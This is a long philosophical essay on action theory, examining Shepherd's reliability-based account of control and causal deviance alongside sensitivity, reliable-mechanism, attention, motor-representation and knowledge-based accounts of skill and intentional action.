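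But fright might reliably weaken his grip, and his plan may require nothing more than that, unlike a plan that requires a trembling hand to hit a glass. He could then meet all three conditions without seeming to have done anything intentionally. This is a version of what Shepherd calls easy success, which is a problem for any theory based on reliability. Even if we leave that problem open, we can't tell whether the climber meets the definition without knowing more about his nerves and his plan than Davidson tells us.

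Frankie fails both the range and the pathway conditions. A home run is far better than anything he normally does, and swinging with his eyes shut hardly ever produces one. His intention did help to cause the home run. Since the definition also applies to parts of a plan, his hard swing can still count as non-deviant.

The conditions also cover consequential deviance. The gunman who misses his victim but kills him by stampeding a herd of pigs might be a good shot, well able to kill the victim. But shots that miss widely rarely kill anyone by causing a stampede, so he fails the pathway condition.

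### What changed after 2014

Shepherd gave an earlier version of the definition in *The Contours of Control* (2014). It also required a match within the agent's normal range, by which he meant statistically normal. But he measured the range across any sufficiently large and well-selected set of circumstances that included the actual one, and he required the behaviour to come about through the pathways *normally responsible* for the agent's successes.

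Tormund's problem can arise under Shepherd's 2014 account, in which the normal execution of an intention is non-deviant so long as the agent has enough control across *some* well-selected set. The set that holds Tormund's rest fixed might qualify, even though he lacks enough control across the set that holds his anxiety fixed. Requiring a comprehensive set built around the actual occasion removes the choice between them.

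He also reversed the conditional frequency in the pathway condition. In 2014, the question was how many of the agent's successes come from a pathway. In 2021, it is how many uses of the pathway end in success:

2014: Pr(J takes W | J reaches L)

2021: Pr(J reaches L | J takes W)

The two frequencies can be very different. Suppose Frankie always swings with his eyes shut and would hit three home runs in a thousand attempts. His blind swing is responsible for all three, so the 2014 frequency is 100%, while the 2021 frequency is 0.3%. Frankie therefore meets the pathway condition on the 2014 wording, and only the range condition excludes him.

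The older wording can also exclude too much. If Bill throws with his left hand one time in fifty and is just as accurate with it, left-handed throws account for very few of his bullseyes. It would be strange to call those bullseyes deviant just because they are rare. The new wording doesn't exclude them for being rare, because it compares the accuracy of his left-handed throws with the accuracy he needs, however seldom he makes them.

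The remaining changes are smaller. The book replaces intentions with the broader class of plan-states and makes the cause condition explicit. It also changes "normal" to "sufficiently normal", which makes clear that the boundary is a matter of judgment.

### Strange and partly deviant success

In Shepherd's example of strange success, a basketball player called Kawhi takes shots that always bounce several times on the rim and often drop in. Nobody would expect a shot to go in like that, but the definition counts the bounces as non-deviant if they keep leading to baskets. Some people find this implausible.

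Shepherd replies that our surprise may show that we had the wrong expectations. Or we may call the shots "strange" because shots like these would usually fail in slightly different circumstances. He sees no problem in that either, since a situation sometimes calls for a method that would normally be poor. The reply seems right, as long as the bounces are reliable in the circumstances at hand. A long run of baskets doesn't establish this, because Kawhi might have been lucky many times. He would have to keep scoring across the comprehensive set, which consists mostly of shots he never took.

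Shepherd's standard for what is normal is how often the pathway works. The example also shows that he does not rely on anyone's expectations, so he can accept Keil's objection to using them as the standard.

Partial deviance is more common. An agent has good control over most of a plan, gets past an obstacle by a fluke, and carries on as before. A hiker crossing a stream might slip, land on the next stepping stone and continue to the hut she was heading for. She did not step onto that stone intentionally, but it would be odd to deny that she walked to the hut intentionally. Shepherd thinks an intentional action can include some deviance, so he doesn't regard such cases as objections. He thinks his definition helps with them because it can be applied to each part of a plan separately. He does not say how much deviance is too much.

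Shepherd considers two basketball shots by Becky, who wants the ball to go in without touching the rim or backboard. One hits the back of the rim hard, takes an odd bounce, grazes the top of the backboard and falls in. The other is closer to what she intended, but it rolls around the rim and out. Although people are inclined to say that she had more control over the shot that went in, Shepherd disagrees, because the odd bounce was deviant and reaching a goal by a deviant route earns the agent no extra credit. It presumably matters where the fluke comes, since Becky's decided whether she scored, while the hiker would probably have reached the hut anyway.

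A single success can depend on more than one fluke. The book's chapter on deviance opens with the last game of Shepherd's school basketball career, which an opponent won with a clumsy flip of the ball. Shepherd likes to imagine that the opponent flipped it because he was unnerved by the boldness of his own intention, and that a wild spin then corrected the terrible angle at which the ball hit the rim. Shepherd calls this double deviance because one fluke came before the ball left the opponent's hand and the other came after.

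### Rare success and the normal range

Suppose an agent's plan works in only 4% of a very large set of circumstances. Success is by definition abnormal for her, so it seems that all her successes must be deviant. Yet people do difficult things intentionally, even though attempts at many of them usually fail.

Shepherd replies that we first need to know whether the successes and failures come about by different pathways. If they do, we should separate them. For example, an agent might succeed in 36 of 50 attempts with a good technique and 4 of 950 with a bad one. The agent's overall success rate is then 4%, but its success rate with the good technique is 72%. If the agent was in a condition to use the good technique on the occasion we are judging, a comprehensive set should reflect this.

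If the pathways are the same, Shepherd says that the success is abnormal but that the agent reached it by a normal pathway. With some tasks, an agent can do no more than give herself a chance of succeeding. He counts both the successes and the failures as non-deviant, and adds that the successes, as successes, involve some luck.

This is hard to reconcile with his definition. The range condition requires the level the agent reaches to be sufficiently normal, and he has just called the success abnormal. The pathway condition is no easier to meet, because the pathway leads to success only 4% of the time. His reply would fit the 2014 wording better, because the usual pathway is responsible for all of her successes. But Frankie's blind swing is also responsible for all of Frankie's successes, and Frankie's home run is supposed to be deviant.

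If we set the thresholds low enough to admit a success rate of 4%, the philosopher's tremor would also meet the pathway condition if it would hit the glass 5% of the time. Making the threshold relative to what the agent can otherwise do does not help much. If the glass were almost out of reach, so that a deliberate attempt would succeed only 4% of the time, the tremor would succeed more often than the attempt and so meet the relative threshold, despite being a tremor.

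A more promising approach is to emphasize the word "range". Shepherd says, in his informal explanation of the pathway condition, that the pathway must lead to "something close to the behavior in question". On this reading, a result can be normal for an agent even if she seldom gets exactly it, as long as she usually gets something near it.

Bill's darts show how this would work. Only 11 in 100 hit the bullseye, but 46 land within an inch of it and another 36 land between one and five inches away. If we treat the bullseye as a point, that outer ring has 24 times the area of the one-inch circle, but fewer darts land in it, so Bill's darts cluster around the bullseye. His ordinary throw usually lands close to the bullseye, so a bullseye he throws that way can meet both conditions, while one caused by a twitch that would send most darts into the wall does not.

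Frankie usually misses the ball completely, which is nowhere near a home run, so he still fails. An archer who hits a distant target 4% of the time and otherwise misses narrowly would pass, but one who hits it 4% of the time by shooting with her eyes shut would fail, because her misses scatter across the field. Each archer's hits and misses could come about through the same pathway, so Shepherd's reply would let both archers pass, which is too generous.

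Some plans don't allow near misses. Suppose a thief has 25 possible codes for a safe and time to try only one. He has a 4% chance of opening it, and a wrong code leaves the door shut. Here we have to apply the definition to the parts of his plan. He has excellent control over entering the code he chose, but whether the safe opens is luck. This agrees with Shepherd's remark that a rare success, as a success, is partly luck, but it means that only the thief's behaviour before the safe opens is non-deviant. If he had time to try every code, opening the safe would be well within his control.

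This reading of "range" leaves the question of whether Bill exercises more control when he hits the bullseye than when he just misses it. EC seems to imply that he does, because the match is better. In *The Contours of Control*, Shepherd discusses the same question using Dwight, who makes half of his free throws. If one goes in and another hits the rim and bounces out, Dwight's attention or the way the ball left his fingers may have differed slightly. But if the pathways did not differ in any relevant way, Shepherd attributes the different results to noise, the slight variation that remains when everything relevant to control is the same. He therefore adds a principle, *Anti-noise*, that differences in content approximation due to noise do not affect how much control the agent exercised.

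The 2021 statement of EC does not include this principle, though Shepherd says elsewhere in the book that noise often makes a range better than a single number for describing how much control an agent exercises. The closeness reading needs something like this principle. If a bullseye counts as normal for Bill because his other darts land nearby, he should get the same credit for a dart that lands half an inch away by the same pathway.

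## Other accounts of control: sensitivity, reliable mechanisms and attention

Shepherd asks how an agent's plan would fare if the circumstances were different and the plan stayed the same, while John Bishop, in *Natural Agency* (1989), asks what the agent would have done with a different intention. On Bishop's definition, which Shepherd quotes, an agent exercises control if and only if the causal link from a basic intention to the matching behaviour is sensitive. A basic intention is an intention to do something directly, such as moving a hand. The link is sensitive if, over a wide enough range of changes to what the agent intended, the behaviour would have changed to match.

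### Changing the intention

Suppose a jug stands beside the glass in Mele's story. If the philosopher had intended to knock over the jug, that intention would have upset him just as much, and his shaking hand would still have hit the glass. His movement was insensitive to which object he intended to hit, so he did not exercise control. When he calmly guides his hand to the glass, he does exercise control, because an intention to knock over the jug would have sent his hand there instead. We can reach both verdicts without estimating how often a tremor hits a glass.

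Sensitivity also deals well with a case that is a problem for Shepherd's account, Pavese's lottery player who plans to lose. His plan nearly always succeeds, but he would almost certainly have lost even if he had planned to win. Changing the target shows that his plan makes no difference to the result. Similarly, asking a language model for thirteen words instead of twelve might show that it writes twelve regardless.

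We have to choose the alternative intentions carefully. If Davidson's climber had intended to tighten his grip, he would not have been unnerved and would probably have tightened it, so the link looks sensitive. An intention closer to his own, such as letting go with only his left hand, shows that it is not. That intention would also have frightened him, and both hands would have opened.

Schlosser makes a related proposal, that an intention must cause and explain a basic action *in virtue of its content*. The philosopher's intention caused the tremor by upsetting him, but what he intended his hand to do does not explain how it moved. When a footballer tries to bend a shot like Beckham, by contrast, she adjusts her kick in response to the content of her intention. She may still miss, because the motor programme that guides the details of her kick is not very reliable. For Schlosser, poor reliability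 limits how much control she has but does not make her kick deviant. Shepherd takes non-deviance to consist in reliability rather than in an explanatory connection between content and behaviour.

### When someone else completes the action

In 1979, Christopher Peacocke described a case in which a patient's movements seem perfectly sensitive to her intentions. A neurophysiologist reads the patient's intention from her brain and stimulates her nerves so that her body moves as she intended. If she had intended a different movement, he would have produced that one. But Peacocke denies that the patient acts, because he holds that agents must originate their own actions. He therefore excludes any causal chain that runs through another person's intentions.

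Bishop thought that this excluded too much. Suppose an assistant merely holds together two wires that connect a patient's nerves. The chain runs through the assistant's intentions, because he holds the wires intentionally, but the patient surely moves her own arm. Bishop therefore added a condition about feedback, the signals about limb position and muscle state that people usually use to adjust a movement as they make it. If the feedback goes to anyone's central mental processes, it must go to the agent's own. The patient with the wires gets the feedback herself, whereas in Peacocke's case only the neurophysiologist gets it.

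*Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance*, an undated conference paper by Jesús Aguilar, argues that this is not enough. The neurophysiologist could also pass the signals back to the patient's brain, so that both of them have the feedback. Bishop can hardly object to a second person carrying signals to the brain, because he already lets the assistant carry them from it. Yet adding the return link doesn't obviously make the neurophysiologist's work the patient's action.

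Aguilar also imagines an agent who sees her movements only through mirrors and fake images. If she succeeds in moving as she intends, he says, the match is accidental even though she meets Bishop's conditions. This example is less persuasive. If different intentions would have led her to make correspondingly different movements, it is hard to see why the match is an accident, and if they wouldn't have, she fails the sensitivity condition.

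The neurophysiologist case is also difficult for Shepherd. If the neurophysiologist always does what the patient intends, her intention helps cause the movement and the pathway through him is reliable. Shepherd must then either accept that the movement is non-deviant or explain why a pathway through another agent is different.

### The pitcher and the ear-wigglers

Peacocke's account of sensitivity is stricter than Bishop's. He requires a one-to-one function from intention to behaviour, so different intentions never lead to the same behaviour.

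Erasmus Mayr replied in 2011 with a case that he took from Scott Sehon, a leading critic of causalism. A baseball pitcher tries to move his arm at 70 miles an hour and succeeds. He could not have adjusted his speed finely enough to produce 69 or 71, so if he had intended either, his arm would still have moved at 70. This gives

f(69) = f(70) = f(71) = 70

and f is not one-to-one. But the pitcher clearly moves his arm intentionally. His intentions are simply more precise than his body.

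The natural response is to require only that *ranges* of intention correspond to ranges of behaviour. For example, the pitcher would have moved his arm more slowly if he had intended 40 miles an hour. Bishop's wording already allows this, because it refers to a wide enough range of differences, not to every small one. Mayr objects that the response abandons Peacocke's idea of what makes something an action, which depends on the one-to-one function. This is a problem for Peacocke, but neither Bishop nor Shepherd needs such a function.

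Mayr's further objection is harder to answer. Agent A can wiggle his ears, but only in one way, so he can't do it faster, harder or on just one side. Agent B cannot wiggle his ears at all, but he intends to, and his intention makes them wiggle by a fluke. In both cases, the ears would have stayed still without the intention, and nothing else about the wiggling depends on what the agent intends. Judged by sensitivity alone, either both men acted or neither did, yet only A acted.

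Shepherd replies that Mayr has not considered enough circumstances. A could wiggle his ears again tomorrow, when tired, or in a different room. B presumably could not, since otherwise Mayr would have no reason to say that B cannot wiggle his ears. A therefore has some control over the wiggling, and B has very little.

The reply works for the case as Mayr describes it, and it shows what reliability adds to sensitivity. It would not work if B's intention always embarrassed him and the embarrassment always made his ears wiggle. B would then succeed as often as A, and Shepherd would have to say either that B can wiggle his ears after all or that something besides success rate distinguishes him from A.

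Shepherd can treat the pitcher's case like that of Bill and his darts. The pitcher may have a great deal of control over his speed to within three miles an hour, but much less to within half a mile an hour.

### One plan and no variant of it

Sensitivity and reliability accounts of control differ on an agent who can carry out only one plan. Shepherd imagines someone who could succeed with her present plan in many different circumstances but could not carry out any of many slightly different plans.

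Suppose a pianist has learned a single piece by rote. She plays it well on unfamiliar pianos and in noisy rooms, but if she tries to change a phrase or play it in another key, she stumbles or falls back into the version she knows. Her success rates might look like this:

| What she intends to play | Her own piano | A strange piano | A noisy room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The piece as she learned it | 96% | 92% | 90% |
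| The piece with one phrase changed | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| The piece in another key | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Shepherd judges her control over the piece she learned by the top row, where the rates are high, while Bishop compares the rows. If she had intended to play the changed phrase, or to play in the other key, she would have failed, so her playing is not sensitive to her intention over a wide enough range. On Bishop's definition, she doesn't exercise control even when she plays the piece perfectly.

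Shepherd explains this by distinguishing control over a plan from control over one's behaviour in general. The pianist has plenty of control over her one plan and exercises it when she plays, though Shepherd would agree that someone so limited does not have much control over her behaviour. As he reads it, Bishop's definition requires control over several plans, or several versions of one plan, for any single performance to count as controlled.

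Shepherd seems right that an agent can control a single performance without being able to give a different one. A pianist who presses harder on a sticking key to bring out the note is controlling what she plays, even though she can't play anything else. Mayr's example of agent A also supports Shepherd, since A can wiggle his ears in only one way and still does it intentionally. But agents badly need the kind of sensitivity Bishop describes, because plans change all the time and an agent who couldn't cope with small changes would be in trouble. Shepherd accepts this, and says that people develop this sensitivity as they become skilled at an activity.

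Keeping the two kinds of control apart also helps us interpret tests. If we change only the pianist's circumstances, we may overestimate how much she can do with a piano. If we change only her intention, we may wrongly conclude that she had no control over the piece she just played.

### Reliable mechanisms

Aguilar's own solution is closer to Shepherd's. According to Shepherd, Aguilar's *Basic causal deviance, action repertoires, and reliability* (2012) requires that the mechanism leading from the mental state to the movement be reliable. Reliability is a measurable capacity of a process or system to satisfy a given goal, and we can assess it by how likely the process or system is to do so.

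This account correctly implies that the philosopher does not hit the glass intentionally, since a tremor is not a reliable way to hit a glass. It also allows A's ear-wiggling to be intentional, because a reliable mechanism may have only one setting. It does not require the agent to have any particular anatomy.

Shepherd suspects that he and Aguilar largely agree, but he has two reservations. Aguilar applies the condition only to overt basic actions, such as moving an arm, while Shepherd also wants to cover mental actions and longer plans. Shepherd also thinks Aguilar pays too little attention to circumstances, which can change how reliable a mechanism is, as Tormund's anxiety and rest do.

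In a 2016 book, Sehon made the more basic objection that Aguilar fails to show that "reliable" is a causal term that doesn't tacitly rely on purposes. Causalists want to explain what it is to act for a purpose by describing causes, and if the description itself relies on purposes, they haven't explained it.

He starts from the premise that the *agent*, and not just some mechanism, must be reliable. Whether she is reliable, he says, depends on what she would have done in other circumstances, and even with different mental states. She might not have the intention at all in those cases, so the test must be whether she would have behaved sensibly given whatever reasons she had, not whether the intention would have led to the same behaviour. On this reading, Aguilar has described an agent who generally responds to her reasons, not a causal chain, and responding to reasons is what the theory was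 meant to explain.

Shepherd thinks that this misreads Aguilar and in any case does not apply to his own account, because he holds the plan-state fixed. To judge whether someone reached for a glass non-deviantly, he considers cases in which she has the same intention but the glass is further away or the light is worse. He does not have to ask what it would have been reasonable for her to do if she had wanted to leave the room instead.

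This answers Sehon's argument, but "success" still refers to a goal. Shepherd can say that the plan-state represents the goal and that behaviour succeeds when it matches what the state represents. He needs no further purpose, but he must assume that a state can represent something as to be done. Most causalists assume the same about human intentions. A critic who thinks we can't make sense of such a state without already thinking of its owner as pursuing purposes will say that the difficulty has moved to the definition of a plan-state.

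### Wu's Many-Many Problem

Bishop, Aguilar and Shepherd all describe control without saying much about how people achieve it. Wayne Wu, in *Experts and Deviants* (2016), thinks this is why causal theories have failed to deal with deviance. In his view, they have left out attention.

A person usually perceives many things she could act on and can respond to each in many ways. If she sees a glass and a jug and could grasp or push either, she has four possible actions. To act, she has to connect one thing she perceives with one response. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem and the set of possible connections a behaviour space. The problem arises even with only one object and one thing to do with it, provided that she could also do nothing. The pianist with a single piece can therefore solve it by choosing whether to play. But Wu argued in 2011 that a creature that could only respond to a stimulus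 in one preset way would have reflexes and would not act.

An intention helps to solve the problem by making one connection more likely than the others. Wu compares this to setting railway switches so that a train from New York goes to Boston. When an agent intends to push a glass, the intention directs her attention to the glass, and seeing where it is then guides her hand. Wu uses "attention" to mean just this selection of something to guide a response. Psychologists rely on the same idea when they design a task that a person can do only by selecting a certain object, and conclude that anyone who does the task has attended to it.

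Wu's main illustration is an experiment that Alfred Yarbus published in 1967. Yarbus tracked people's eyes as they looked at a painting of a man returning to his family after time away, and gave them different tasks. They looked at the figures when they had to remember the clothes, at the objects when they had to remember what was in the room, and at the faces when they had to estimate how long the man had been away. The painting stayed the same, so the change in task explains the change in where they looked. People presumably did not intend each eye movement, so Wu counts the details of those movements as automatic. For him, a single action can be controlled in the respects that the agent intended and automatic in the rest.

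He concludes that an agent exercises control in doing something if she does it as a result of an intention that solves the Many-Many Problem by directing "appropriate attention-mediated coupling". Coupling is his term for the connection between what the agent perceives and how she responds. He suggests that the converse may also hold.

Wu applies this to a case from Roderick Chisholm. A man intends to murder his uncle, and the intention agitates him so much that he drives too fast and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. The intention caused the death, but it did not direct the nephew's attention to his uncle so that he could steer towards him. In Wu's variation, a man in a brightly coloured fur coat catches the nephew's eye. The nephew steers where he is looking and kills the man, who is his uncle. Here the nephew's attention guides his steering, but his attention was drawn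 by the coat rather than by his intention.

Davidson's climber is a harder case, because he doesn't need to look at anything. Wu thinks the climber would normally attend, without being aware of it, to the current state of his hand, and that this attention would guide how he relaxed it. Nervousness opens the hand without using that information. Wu expects some readers to deny that this is attention, and says they can accept the rest of the explanation if they call it selection within the motor system.

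### Can attention go wrong in the same way?

Shepherd values Wu's work on how people control what they do, but has two objections to it as an account of deviance. The first, which he also raises against Goldman, is that other kinds of agents may act by other mechanisms. The second, more serious objection concerns the word "appropriate". If coupling can be either deviant or non-deviant, Wu still has to explain the difference, which is what we wanted from the account. If all coupling is appropriate by default, the word adds nothing, and we have to believe that the flukes that affect intention never affect attention.

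Shepherd gives no example of such a fluke, but we can adapt Wu's. Suppose the nephew intends to run his uncle over, and this fills him with such dread of his uncle that he cannot look away when he sees him on the pavement. He steers where he is looking and hits him. His intention explains where he looks, and where he looks guides the car, but he does not seem to have run his uncle over intentionally. The link even looks sensitive, since if he had intended to run over his aunt, he might have stared at her and hit her instead. Wu can say this coupling was not appropriate, but he would have to explain why. Shepherd would ask how often drivers who stare in dread actually hit the person they are staring at.

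Wu's book *Movements of the Mind* (2023) changes the role of intention. In *Wu, Movements of the Mind. Post 1*, his summary of its first chapter, he says that intentions are parts of actions rather than causes of them, and that they bias how the agent solves what he now calls a Selection Problem. A bias, he explains in *Prècis of Movements of the Mind*, is an internal factor that gives one possible action priority over others and explains why that action occurred if the agent performs it.

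If intentions bias actions rather than cause them, we can still ask whether they bias them in the right way. The nephew's intention made it more likely that he would hit his uncle, and it helps to explain why he did. Neither summary specifies what would make this the wrong kind of biasing. The *Précis* treats a feature of an action as controlled when it is due to the agent's intending it, "subject to all the caveats about action causation", and deviance is presumably among those caveats. Shepherd does not repeat his objection in his review of the book, *Wu, Wayne (2023). Movements of the Mind*. He asks whether one technical definition of control can serve every purpose, and doubts that intention is as closely tied to working memory as Wu believes.

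*Problems for Selection Problems* (2024) disputes Wu's claim that every action solves a Selection Problem. It takes him to mean a choice among several causally possible alternatives, and objects that some intentional actions are causally necessitated. Wu also offers a weaker claim, that most actions of philosophical interest solve such problems. The weaker claim may be enough for a study of how people act, but a definition of control has to cover the other actions too.

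### Motor representations

Other philosophers look for the missing link in the motor system. A motor representation specifies the outcome of a movement in a form that the motor system can use to carry it out. Since an intention is usually thought to have the form of a sentence, these philosophers have to explain how the two come to match. Yukun Chen, in *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, a paper accepted in August 2025, compares four proposals:

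- Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia suggest that an intention can have the content "do that", where "that" picks out whatever the motor representation specifies.
- Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie think that people have concepts of actions they can perform, and that these concepts activate stored patterns of movement.
- Shepherd, in work from 2017, holds that some intentions have motor content as well as sentence-like content.
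- Gabriele Ferretti and Silvano Zipoli Caiani argue that intentions and motor representations share a motor format.

Chen argues that none of these solves the problem of deviance, even if the match is explained. In one of Chen's cases, John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but the stress gives him cramps that lower him smoothly to one knee. He has the right intention and a normal motor representation of kneeling, but he doesn't kneel intentionally. In another case, Jane means to raise her arm, but an unrelated neurological spasm raises it at just that moment. This case is less useful because her intention doesn't cause the movement, so causalists can already exclude it.

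Defenders of motor representations could answer the case of John by requiring that the motor representation produce the movement, not just match it. But then John's panic might trigger his motor representation of kneeling before he had decided to go ahead, and we would have to ask whether that step was deviant. Chen suggests giving up causalism and adopting Wu's idea that intentions bias movements. Since John's intention also made him more likely to end up on one knee, Chen would still have to say which ways of biasing a movement count as control.

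## Skill and knowledge

A professional golfer and a beginner may sink the same long putt with the same intention, but only the professional's putt shows skill. So skill is plausibly what the agent lacks in cases of deviance. Some philosophers understand skill much as Shepherd understands control, in terms of how reliably the agent succeeds. Others think skill is a kind of knowledge, in which case an agent could succeed reliably and still lack it.

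### Mele and Moser's analysis

Alfred Mele and Paul Moser gave skill a place in the definition of intentional action in 1994. Shepherd, who builds his own account by revising theirs, still considers it the most detailed and convincing analysis. On their definition, as he quotes it, a person intentionally does something, A, if and only if she meets four conditions at the time:

- *Action:* she does A, and her doing it is an action.
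- *Plan:* in doing A, she suitably follows a plan that belongs to one of her intentions.
- *Evidence or skill:* either A comes about in much the way that her evidence as a whole made most probable, or her doing A manifests a suitably reliable skill at doing it in that way.
- *Reliability:* her route to A is one whose success is suitably predictable in her circumstances, and this depends on her having suitably reliable control over whether she succeeds when A is her goal.

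Mele and Moser say that a person has some skill at doing A in a particular manner if and only if, when she intends to do A in that manner and the situation is suitable, she has a greater-than-chance propensity to do so. Someone who wants to avoid rolling a double with two fair dice will succeed five times in six on average, but Mele and Moser deny that this takes skill. Their view poses a difficulty for Shepherd if control is just reliable success.

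Mele and Moser explain "predictable" by imagining an observer who has the agent's own evidence, without anything false in it, and who knows how skilled she is. This observer should be able to reasonably predict that the agent will do A by carrying out her plan. Shepherd takes this to be a way of estimating the agent's success-rate, so he thinks possession of control covers it. Mele and Moser don't define following a plan, but Shepherd says an agent follows a plan when she exercises control in bringing her behaviour close enough to it. He drops their *action* condition because he wants to explain what makes behaviour an action.

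### Ann and the litmus paper

Mele and Moser include evidence because of cases like Ann's. Ann works at an orchestra hall, where she gives red admission slips to women and blue ones to men. She keeps the blue slips in her left pocket and the red ones in her right, and hands them out without looking. One slip in her left pocket is white litmus paper that turns blue when a bare hand touches it. Ann wears gloves, so the paper stays white until she gives it to a man, Harry. It then turns blue, so Harry ends up with a blue slip, as Ann intended.

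For Mele and Moser, this is a coincidence, because Ann's evidence indicated that she was handing over a slip that was already blue, and what happened was quite different. Her skill doesn't help her meet the condition either, because she is skilled at handing out ordinary slips, and that is not how Harry got a blue one.

Shepherd agrees that evidence can matter, but thinks it matters only through its effect on the agent's plans. Misleading evidence tends to lead to plans with bad directions, which succeed less often. He therefore replaces the requirement about evidence with one about the quality of the plan. A plan can be good even when it is based on misleading evidence. In his example, a high jumper named Harriet has a visual defect that makes the bar look higher than it is, so she jumps with extra force and clears it more reliably than she would if she saw it correctly.

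This explains why evidence is usually worth having, but it doesn't settle Ann's case. Her plan is excellent, since taking a slip from her left pocket works night after night. Shepherd would have to say that the pathway was unreliable on this occasion. Whether it was depends on what we hold fixed. Handing over a white slip would leave a man with a blue one every time if we hold fixed that the slip is litmus paper, but hardly ever if other kinds of white paper could have been in her pocket. Mele and Moser avoid this choice by comparing what happened with what Ann had reason to expect.

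### Control and a good plan

Shepherd defines intentional action as, roughly, exercising enough control in carrying out a good plan. In full, an agent J intentionally does A if and only if:

- one or more of J's plan-states cause J's behaviour;
- the behaviour comes close enough to a relevant part of the plan;
- it does so because J exercises control over it;
- the behaviour comes close enough to being a case of A; and
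- J's plan is good, in the sense that following it with a certain degree of control is a reliable way to do A across the comprehensive set of circumstances.

In Shepherd's example, the basketball player LeBron James plans to fly from Cleveland to Los Angeles. He tells his driver which airport to go to, finds the right plane and arrives, so he has gone to Los Angeles intentionally. If he had boarded the wrong plane and strong winds had blown it to Los Angeles, he would not have gone there intentionally. The last condition also excludes someone who perfectly follows a recipe that almost never works and happens to get a good cake.

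"Close enough" can include some actions that the agent never specifically planned. Mele describes a woman mowing her lawn who seems to take each step intentionally, even though she has no separate intention to take it. Shepherd is inclined to agree, and says that each step can come close enough to her general plan of pushing the mower around the lawn. But he does not count every foreseen result as intentional. In Gilbert Harman's example, a sniper knows that his shot will alert the enemy. Alerting them is not part of his plan, so on Shepherd's account he does not do it intentionally.

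### Fish and the difference between control and skill

Shepherd describes a basketball player, Fish, who can pull off nearly every move he plans. But his plans are bad and seldom help his team win, even when he executes them perfectly. His coaches may prefer a player with slightly less control who chooses more useful moves. Fish scores highly on PC, which measures how well he carries out his plans, but poorly on GC when the goal is winning.

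Fish is still skilled at some types of action. To be skilled at an action-type such as juggling, on Shepherd's account, is to have enough control with respect to good plans for doing it. This kind of skill has three dimensions:

- *Completeness* is the share of the component behaviours, such as tossing and catching, over which the agent has very high control.
- *Control* is the agent's rate of success at plans to juggle, or at their components, counting only non-deviant successes.
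- *Plan quality* is how well the agent's plans lead to success, given what that agent can do.

A plan's quality depends on the agent, because a plan that works for a tall, slow player may be useless to a short, fast one. Shepherd notes that some dreamers make plans that would work very well for somebody else.

Most of the skills people care about involve many types of action. A surgeon needs dexterous hands, but also has to understand what can go wrong with a part of the body and adapt to differences between patients. Shepherd calls a field like surgery an *action domain*. An ideal of success defines a domain, usually together with some goals, an ordering of their importance, and limits on what can happen and what agents may do. In basketball, the ideal is to score more points than the other team, so scoring and stopping the opponent from scoring are central goals, and making crisp bounce-passes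 is a lesser one. Teaching is harder to describe because people disagree about what counts as success.

For Shepherd, an agent is skilled at a domain if her success rates are high enough by the domain's standards, and she succeeds because she plans well and has control over her behaviour. Her plans must reliably be among the best available to her. He again distinguishes three dimensions, this time of skill. *Height* is her success rate at a goal, *breadth* is how many of the domain's goals she can reach at a given rate, and *depth* is the range of circumstances in which she can do so. A tennis player who wins only on clay has height but little depth, while a baseball player who can fill in at several positions but excels at none has breadth but not much height. Central goals and common circumstances usually count for more, and sometimes there is no answer to which of two people is more skilled.

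This account has the surprising result that great natural advantages can give an agent skill. El Oso is a boxer who is eight feet tall and weighs 575 pounds. His hands and feet are slow and his punches are not very accurate, but he can absorb any blow, and when he lands a punch he breaks ribs. He has won all 57 of his fights by knockout. Shepherd says that El Oso has "skill for free", which he contrasts with skill that comes from tuning. He admits that this departs from ordinary usage, but thinks that an account of skill that left out raw ability would fail to explain many of the successes it is supposed to explain.

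### Skill as a disposition to know

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, in a 2017 paper that Shepherd discusses, deny that strength is part of skill. They say that a strong man might win a boxing match because of his strength, despite having little skill at boxing. In their view, skill at a type of action is a mental disposition to form knowledge suitable for guiding actions of that type. A tennis player's skill would then show directly in what she comes to know during a rally, such as where the ball will land, and only indirectly in her strokes, which are skilled if this knowledge guides them.

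Shepherd objects that this separates skill too sharply from carrying out actions. He asks what it would be to become more skilled. Stanley and Williamson suggest that it might mean acquiring the relevant knowledge faster, acquiring more of it, or acquiring better information. But acquiring knowledge faster is not always better, and more facts can distract an agent who has to act. Their account therefore seems to allow someone to become more skilled in a way that makes her perform worse. They could reply that distracting facts are not suitable for guiding action, but then we would be judging the knowledge by what it does for the action, and they treat the action as secondary.

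Pavese and Beddor, in *Skills as Knowledge*, are much more sympathetic to explaining skill by knowledge, but they also reject this version. They imagine Amanda, a bright pupil who usually listens carefully but is distracted on the morning her teacher explains quadratic equations. If she listened, she would soon be able to solve them. She seems disposed to have the knowledge that would guide her, yet she is not skilled at solving quadratic equations. Stanley and Williamson might say that she is disposed only to *acquire* the knowledge, not to *have* it. Pavese and Beddor doubt that this distinction helps, because acquiring knowledge is just coming to have it. The example is convincing, since a quick learner who has not yet learned something is not skilled at it.

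### Pavese on knowing how

Carlotta Pavese connects skill to knowledge the agent already has. She defends *intellectualism*, the view that knowing how to do something consists in knowing that something is true. On this view, someone knows how to swim if she knows, of some way of swimming, that she could swim that way. Pavese also holds that someone is skilled at a task if and only if she knows well enough how to perform it.

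One of her arguments, as Shepherd reconstructs it, concerns the ability to act intentionally:

1. To succeed in intentionally doing A, a person must have a true belief about how to do A.
2. So she is not in a position to do A intentionally unless she has such a belief.
3. She does not have the ability to do A intentionally unless she is in a position to do so.
4. So the ability to do A intentionally requires a true belief about how to do A.

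Pavese then argues that the belief must amount to knowledge. If someone sets out for the Colosseum and gets there, her beliefs about where it is help explain why she succeeded. But if those beliefs were true only by luck, they would not show that her arrival was more than a fluke.

Shepherd rejects the first premise. He borrows an example from Mele, who once answered a knock at his office door while he was typing. Mele did so intentionally, but he recalls no conscious belief that he would probably succeed, and he sees no need to suppose that he had an unconscious one. On this view, an intention requires only that the person does *not* believe that she will probably fail. Pavese points out that we often learn how to do things by being told, as when a tennis coach corrects a pupil's grip, and that this is easy to explain if knowing how involves belief. Shepherd replies that people also learn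 without being told, as the young Björn Borg did when he spent hours hitting a ball against a garage door.

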